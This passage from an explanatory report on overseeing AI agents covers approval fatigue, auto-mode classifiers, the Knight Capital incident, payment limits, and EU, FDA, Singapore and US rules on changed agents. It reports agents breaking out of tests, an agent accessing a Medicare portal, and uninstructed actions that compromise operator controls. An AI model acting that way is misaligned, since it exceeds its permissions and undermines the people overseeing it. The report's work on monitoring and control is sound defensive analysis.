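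Participants found and fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. An operator therefore can't rely on reviewers to report when they are unsure. Time spent was a better guide. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of that difference may be the time it takes to repair a fault.

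The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did. For the invoice agent, this suggests choosing a reviewer who knows invoices well.

### Approval by habit

Repeated approval can also become automatic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with the text of a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared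 after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people at different points. Those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, across 11,429 reviews. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

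Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less.

In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% said they sometimes reduce or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of a lack of time, fatigue or too much information. Only 30.8% review changes step by step.

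### The case for fewer approvals

If people approve nearly everything, asking them less often may reduce safety only slightly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues against rules that require a person to approve every action. It found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

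In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most of its individual and team customers. In this mode a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checks each action in place of the user. Given the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, it blocked 89.0%. The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total to 89.6%. Vorwerck (2026) adds in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

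All these figures come from a company that sells the product, but the gap in the experiment is too large to dismiss. Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

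Passi and Singh reply that oversight needs some friction, meaning deliberate points at which people can inspect, redirect or halt the work. They add that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent. Nobody is present to interrupt an unattended agent, so the habits of experienced users at their desks are little help at night. Auto mode uses a classifier to detect actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. If the invoice agent approves what looks like a bill for €5.20, the approval does not obviously fit any of these categories, so the classifier may not flag it.

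The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and Passi and Singh don't ask people to review every action. The evidence supports dropping approvals for routine steps if people spend the time they save on a few important checks. People may also give larger questions more attention. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though some may do so only because they have changed their minds about what they want.

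### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A failure in automated share trading shows which checks matter when software acts faster than people can. Knight Capital was a US brokerage whose order router, SMARS, sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges without a person approving each one. It followed fixed rules and contained no language model. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened:

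1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg divided a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when they had filled it. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that told it when to stop, and did not test it again.
2. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on SMARS's eight servers, in stages, for a trading programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work.
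3. From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
4. The market opened at 9:30. The eighth server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer knew when to stop.
5. While engineers searched for the cause, SMARS stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

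In 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460 million. According to SEC (2013), it later paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight installed the code in stages, but this gave no warning because the orders that used it did not arrive until 1 August. Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up as the market opened, so the main problem was not that nobody was watching. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not stop orders. The account in which the unexplained trades collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders.

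| Missing procedure | What it could have changed |
|---|---|
| A new test after engineers moved the counter | Revealed in 2005 that Power Peg no longer stopped |
| A second person to check the installation | Found the missed server before 1 August |
| Treating the emails as alerts | Given staff up to 89 minutes to act before the market opened |
| A comparison of orders entering and leaving SMARS | Exposed the surplus orders soon after 9:30 |
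| A limit that stops orders automatically | Capped the loss without anyone knowing the cause |
| A written rule on when to disconnect | Let staff halt trading first and look for the fault afterwards |

The SEC concludes that the second check or proper use of the emails could have prevented the incident. That is easier to see in hindsight, and a company that adds only those two checks may have a different accident next time. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. The SEC criticises Knight for fixing little more than that problem. The automatic limit and the rule on disconnecting are more broadly useful, because they also work against faults nobody has foreseen.

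### Who can stop the agent

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords and order a rerun. Otherwise people tend to improvise. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers' oversight of coding agents as ad hoc practices that keep changing.

The invoice company could name the employee and a deputy for her days off, and put in writing that either may stop the agent without asking a manager. The rule should also say when to stop it. For example, if the bank's records show a large payment that the agent never referred, she should stop the agent before investigating. A false alarm delays 200 invoices by a day, which is a small harm compared with letting a real fault continue. Without such a rule, people may wait until they are certain, or decide that an alert is harmless, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June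 2026. She should stop the agent by cutting off its access to the payment system, because an instruction to the model might not work.

At three in the morning, neither the employee nor her deputy may answer. The company therefore needs a safe state, a restricted mode that the harness switches the agent to if nobody responds to an alert within, say, 30 minutes. In its safe state, the invoice agent could keep reading invoices and preparing decisions, but none of its approvals would take effect. The right safe state depends on the work. An agent halfway through moving a database may have to finish or reverse its current step before it stops, because stopping partway could leave the data unusable.

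Claude Code's auto mode has a simple version of this. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, it goes back to asking the user for approval, so the agent waits if the user is asleep.

An alarm may also be silent because it is broken, so the company can make the agent's permission to approve payments expire after two nights unless the employee renews it.

### Reviewing random runs as well as flagged ones

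The employee should investigate the runs that a monitor flags and also read a random sample of the rest. A random sample can reveal kinds of faults that nobody predicted.

After the faulty library update, the agent approves 186 invoices a night, including six that should have gone to a person. If the employee checks ten approved invoices at random each morning, she has about a 28% chance of drawing at least one of the six. On average, she would find the fault after three or four nights.

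This assumes that she recognises every wrong approval she sees. If she noticed only 40% of them, roughly the rate at which Dissanayake's participants fixed silent faults, her chance of catching one would fall to about 12% a morning and the average delay would rise to about eight nights. Showing her the original invoice, the amount the model received and the decision together could therefore help as much as doubling the sample. Even then, a sample of ten would rarely include a fault that affects one invoice in 10,000.

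The experiment also suggests some ways to keep reviewers alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the study found no overall difference between silent faults before and after a visible failure. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier programs had done. Practice may explain some of that improvement, but telling reviewers what they missed takes little effort. The company could also mix a few deliberately wrong approvals into the sample to measure how many the employee catches and remind her that faults exist.

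Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person look at long runs of approvals by the same reviewer. Nobody in their study tried either measure.

### Limits on the damage between reviews

Reviews always leave a gap in which the agent acts alone. The company can limit what is at stake in that gap, even if it has no idea what might go wrong. If the payment system never pays out more than *L* euros a night on the agent's approval alone, and *D* nights of payments go out before someone stops the agent, then

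maximum loss = *L* × *D*

Suppose the 180 smaller invoices on a normal night add up to €90,000, and the company sets the nightly limit at €100,000. The most it can lose is €100,000 if someone stops the agent after one night, €500,000 after five nights and €3 million after 30. Losses could only be that high if every payment were wrong, so the actual loss would almost certainly be far smaller.

If the company can afford to lose at most €200,000 and needs five nights to notice a fault, the formula gives a limit of €40,000, which is less than half of a normal night's payments. To make its normal payments, the company can find faults faster, which allows a higher limit, or have a person release everything above €40,000. The two-night expiry keeps *D* at two even if nobody notices anything, so the limit can stay at €100,000. But if the employee renews the agent's permission out of habit, the agent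 can pay out another €200,000 over the next two nights.

A limit can also reveal a fault. The faulty library adds six large invoices, together worth more than €30,000, to the agent's approvals, so the night's total passes €120,000. The payment system stops at €100,000 and holds the rest, and the employee learns on the first morning that something is wrong. This works only if the payment system adds up the amounts it will actually pay, because in the agent's figures the six invoices come to about €31.

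Narrower limits can reduce the worst-case loss further. An attacker stealing the company's money has to move it into an account he controls, so the company could cap total payments to new or recently changed bank accounts at €5,000 a night. Five nights of that kind of fraud would then cost at most €25,000. Suppliers rarely change banks, so the limit would seldom delay a genuine payment.

Similar limits can apply to the number of emails an agent sends or records it changes. They don't help when a single action can do all the damage, such as publishing a file of passwords. The agent should wait for a person to approve such actions, even if that means waiting until morning. They may be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible, which would be one or two in a run of 200 actions.

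## What do laws and standards require after an agent has changed?

A payment limit works the same way whichever version of the agent is running, but an approval is based on the version that someone examined. If a company audits its invoice agent in March and the agent's number library changes in April, the audit report describes a version the company no longer uses.

The EU's AI Act requires a new examination after certain changes. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of future changes in advance, together with the tests for them. Most other rules about changes to agents are voluntary.

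### Which agents the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products that need an outside assessment under EU safety law. Others serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* explains that an Annex III system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. This exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

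The invoice agent isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list approving suppliers' bills, however much money is involved. Most coding agents aren't high-risk either, for the same reason.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes an office assistant that personnel staff gradually start using to compare job candidates. An agent connected to all of a company's systems might begin such work by itself. Under Article 25, a company that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, but in these cases nobody decided on a new purpose. CERRE considers the rule poorly suited to such agents and calls for official guidance. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes the report, and all three have an interest in how strictly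 regulators apply the Act.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet, because an amending regulation postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in products. Systems already in service on those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool put into service in November 2027 could stay exempt for years unless its design changed significantly, so its owner would have a reason to describe updates as small.

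### What the Act requires for high-risk systems

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to screen job applications. Under the Act, the company that developed and sells the agent is the provider, and the retailer is the deployer.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies and stop it |
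| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it according to the provider's instructions, suspend it if it may present a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how it performs after sale |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days |

Article 12 requires logs that help people recognise a substantial modification, the Act's term for a change that can make a new assessment necessary. But it doesn't explicitly require a hiring agent's logs to record the version of every library. A provider could log each decision in detail and still be unable to tell which decisions came from a faulty version.

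The deployer's duty to monitor also depends on the provider's instructions. If the instructions are to check the agent's average accuracy each month, the retailer could follow them and miss a fault that affects only a few applicants. A change in behaviour counts as a serious incident only if it leads to consequences such as serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A fall in the number of shortlisted applicants alone wouldn't have to be reported, but discrimination against a group of applicants might.

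### When an update is a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system, after it goes on the market or into service, that meets two conditions. First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Second, the change either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

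The law treats a substantially modified system as new and requires another conformity assessment. The EU's general guide to product rules, as summarised by CERRE, says that companies don't have to repeat tests of aspects the change hasn't affected. For hiring tools and most other listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so a new assessment may not involve an outside examiner.

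Suppose the provider of the hiring agent's hosted model replaces it without notice, under the same name, and the initial assessment didn't anticipate this. With the new model, older applicants reach the shortlist less often than equally qualified younger ones. The update would probably be a substantial modification, because the high-risk requirements cover accuracy and bias. If the new model ranked applicants as well and as fairly as the old one, the update probably wouldn't be a substantial modification. The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone noticed the change, so the agent could legally need a new assessment while the company that sells it believes nothing has changed.

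CERRE discusses a similar case, in which a software vendor replaces the model inside a hiring tool and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. It concludes that whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such updates. If the model's developer makes the change, it is also unclear who has modified the hiring tool. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider, but a model developer with thousands of customers may not know the tool exists.

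Changes to the software around the model can matter too. *Recital 128* of the EU AI Act gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Suppose an agent screens job applications, and an update makes its date library read the month first. An applicant writes that she held a job from 05/01/2023 to 04/03/2025, meaning 5 January to 4 March, which is almost 26 months. The library now reads this as 1 May to 3 April, which is 23 months. If the job requires two years' experience, the agent now rejects her.

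This update affects accuracy and could put applicants from some countries at a disadvantage, so it may well be a substantial modification. An update that only made the library faster would normally count as maintenance. The version numbers could look the same in both cases, so the provider has to know that the version has changed and test the new one before it can tell whether the law requires a new assessment.

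Many small updates can also add up to a large change, even if none is substantial alone. CERRE suggests that regulators consider periodic reviews of a system's accumulated changes, which would work like a fixed baseline in monitoring. It adds that the benefit has to be weighed against the extra work for companies, and recommends that routine updates generally not trigger a new assessment.

Providers can avoid some reassessments by planning for changes in the initial assessment. The Act explicitly allows this for systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider determined and assessed the changes in advance. According to CERRE, the changes must stay within the limits of that risk assessment. Providers therefore have an incentive to describe future changes broadly, but a plan that permitted any "performance improvement" would make the definition almost useless.

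### Change control plans for medical devices

The FDA has a more developed procedure for planned changes to medical devices. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before it significantly changes an authorised device. In December 2022 the US Congress added an exception, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without another application.

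The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain:

1. a description of a limited number of specific changes
2. a protocol that says how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, and what results it must achieve
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes affect one another

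In an invented example, a program looks for small growths in lung scans, and its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it for new types of scanner. Each new version must find at least 92% of the growths in a fixed set of test scans and do no worse than the old version on existing scanners. If a version meets both conditions, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. Otherwise, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A version that also looks for heart disease needs a new application whatever its score, because the plan doesn't cover that purpose.

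This resembles the compatibility gates that some software teams use, except that the regulator sees the tests and thresholds before the manufacturer knows the results. Under EU rules, the maker of a hiring tool would usually assess its own plan.

The method could work for an agent with a narrow task. The invoice company could decide in advance what results a replay of past invoices must produce before it accepts a new number library, which would make a bad result harder to excuse.

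Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general agent that both repairs programs and books travel. The lung program has one purpose, and specialists can agree on which scans show a growth. Nobody can assemble a fixed set of cases that represents everything a general agent may do. A plan also covers changes that the manufacturer makes and can test before release, so it can't give the same assurance when another company replaces a hosted model without notice.

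Even an approved change to one system can cause problems in another. CERRE describes a hospital program that estimates how likely patients are to die or suffer complications after surgery. An update within the program's change plan makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But another vendor's alarm system, which nobody has changed, uses these estimates to set how closely each patient is monitored, and it may now miss some who are getting worse. The parts of an agent depend on each other in the same way, so separate change plans for the model, the tools and the harness would not guarantee that the whole agent still works.

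### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and applies to ordinary business agents, including those that the EU would not class as high-risk.

The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and data before deploying it, make named people accountable, and set checkpoints where a person must approve important actions. It also covers technical controls and user training. It advises organisations to test an agent before release, introduce it gradually, and continue to monitor and test it afterwards. The invoice company would therefore run its tests on a schedule as well as after changes to its own code. The framework doesn't define how much change requires a new approval, and it creates no legal duty to report a change.

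### The US practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several tests that summer, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with such incidents. NIST (standards), NSA (intelligence) and CISA (cyber defence) set them out in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy them.

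The document defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but didn't.

This definition covers only some harmful behaviour changes. The invoice agent's wrong approvals don't fit it well, because the agent follows its instructions correctly but receives the wrong number. If an attacker had hidden instructions in an invoice, the agencies would treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed, so the attack would not be the main cause of a control incident. The attack could still be a cybersecurity incident under the existing rules.

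The practices deal with incidents more than routine updates, but several of them are useful after any change. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises all ten. They recommend that operators:

- monitor the model, the harness, the computer it runs on and the network, and keep the logs where the agent can't alter them
- rebuild the agent from verified copies of its model, harness code and tool settings after an incident
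- replay the incident before restarting, to check that the new controls would have caught it
- notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised, and meet existing legal duties to report
- share further details of incidents and near-misses with the government voluntarily

TechRadar's opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that the NIST document is written for AI laboratories and not for the organisations their agents have harmed. It also argues that the document's monitoring advice omits the accounts and access tokens that a deployed agent uses to act on other systems. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point about access tokens is sound, since the receiving system's records are often the best evidence of what an agent did there. The complaint about victims is only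 partly fair, because the document's practices include having laboratories notify them.

Voluntary advice doesn't guarantee that laboratories will notify anyone promptly. OpenAI told Australia about its agent's access to the Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. The company had documented the access by day 55, so a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the delay to 58 days at most. The rest of the delay was the time the company took to notice the access, which a reporting deadline wouldn't shorten.

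A bill in the US Senate, S. 5601, includes a 72-hour deadline, but the deadline would apply only to the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers and only to security incidents that pose an acute risk to national security. The Vanguard USA reported in October that the bill was with a Senate committee and had not become law.

Voluntary practices may still have legal consequences. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the October document to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, including in contracts and lawsuits, but no court has yet confirmed this. Companies also lack detailed official advice on monitoring agents after release. NIST (2026) reported in March that experts had repeatedly called for more.

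### Who has to announce a change

Companies rarely control every part of the agents they use, but they are still responsible for how they use them. In guidelines on the AI Act's transparency rules, the European Commission describes a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that this "does not necessarily require technical control". The retailer is therefore responsible for how it uses the hiring agent, even though it can't inspect the model.

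To do its part, the retailer needs to know when the agent changes. CERRE finds the AI Act largely silent on how companies should notify each other of modifications. Some of its rules come close:

| Change to the hiring agent | Who knows first | What the Act requires them to tell others |
|---|---|---|
| A new hosted model under the same name | Model provider | It must keep its documentation current for companies that build on the model |
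| A new version of a commercial tool | Tool maker | It must agree in writing with the agent's provider on the information and help it will supply |
| A new version of a free, open-source library | The library's maintainers | Nothing, because they are exempt from the written agreement |
| New scoring weights or a lower threshold for the shortlist | Retailer | Apparently no direct duty to tell the original provider, even if the change is substantial |

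A model provider could keep its documentation current by updating it on the day it changes the model, and the retailer might still not find out until weeks later. The written agreement could require advance notice, but the Act doesn't set a notice period. If the retailer's new settings amounted to a substantial modification, the retailer would become the provider and have to arrange a new assessment.

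Contracts could fill some of these gaps. A NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. But incident notices usually come after the harm, and a small company that accepts a provider's standard terms has little power to demand more.

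### Should notice be mandatory?

The main argument for a legal duty to notify customers is that a model provider knows when it intends to replace a model and can tell all of them with one message. Without that message, each customer has to run its own endpoint tests, which may miss the change or raise false alarms. Customers also can't meet a legal duty to reassess a changed system if they don't know it has changed. Chauvin and colleagues found that asking the provider afterwards may not help.

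One argument against such a duty is that operators would probably stop reading the notices if every provider announced every change. Claude Code alone averaged more than one release a day for part of April 2026. CERRE also warns that treating too many updates as substantial could discourage companies from improving their systems. Advance notice of a security fix could help attackers, and a detailed notice might reveal trade secrets.

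A provider also can't warn customers about effects it doesn't know about. Anthropic could have announced its change to idle sessions in March 2026, but not the bug that came with it. Even so, a dated notice would have let customers compare the date of the change with when their problems began.

These objections are strongest against a duty to describe every change in detail, and a narrower duty would avoid most of them. Providers could announce in advance when they will replace a model or change a default setting, and report security fixes afterwards. With each answer, they could also return an identifier that changes whenever the model or its serving software does. The harness could record the identifier in its configuration fingerprint, and software could start the operator's tests when it changes, without anyone having to read a notice. No provider would have to reveal what it had changed.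 But a busy provider might change its serving software several times a day, so the law would have to specify which changes count. Nobody has tested how well operators would use such a system.

None of this would have helped the invoice company. Its agent isn't high-risk, and the fault came from a library. If the library is free and open-source, the company may have no contract with its maintainers and no right to any notice from them. It would have to learn about version 4.2 from its own lock file.
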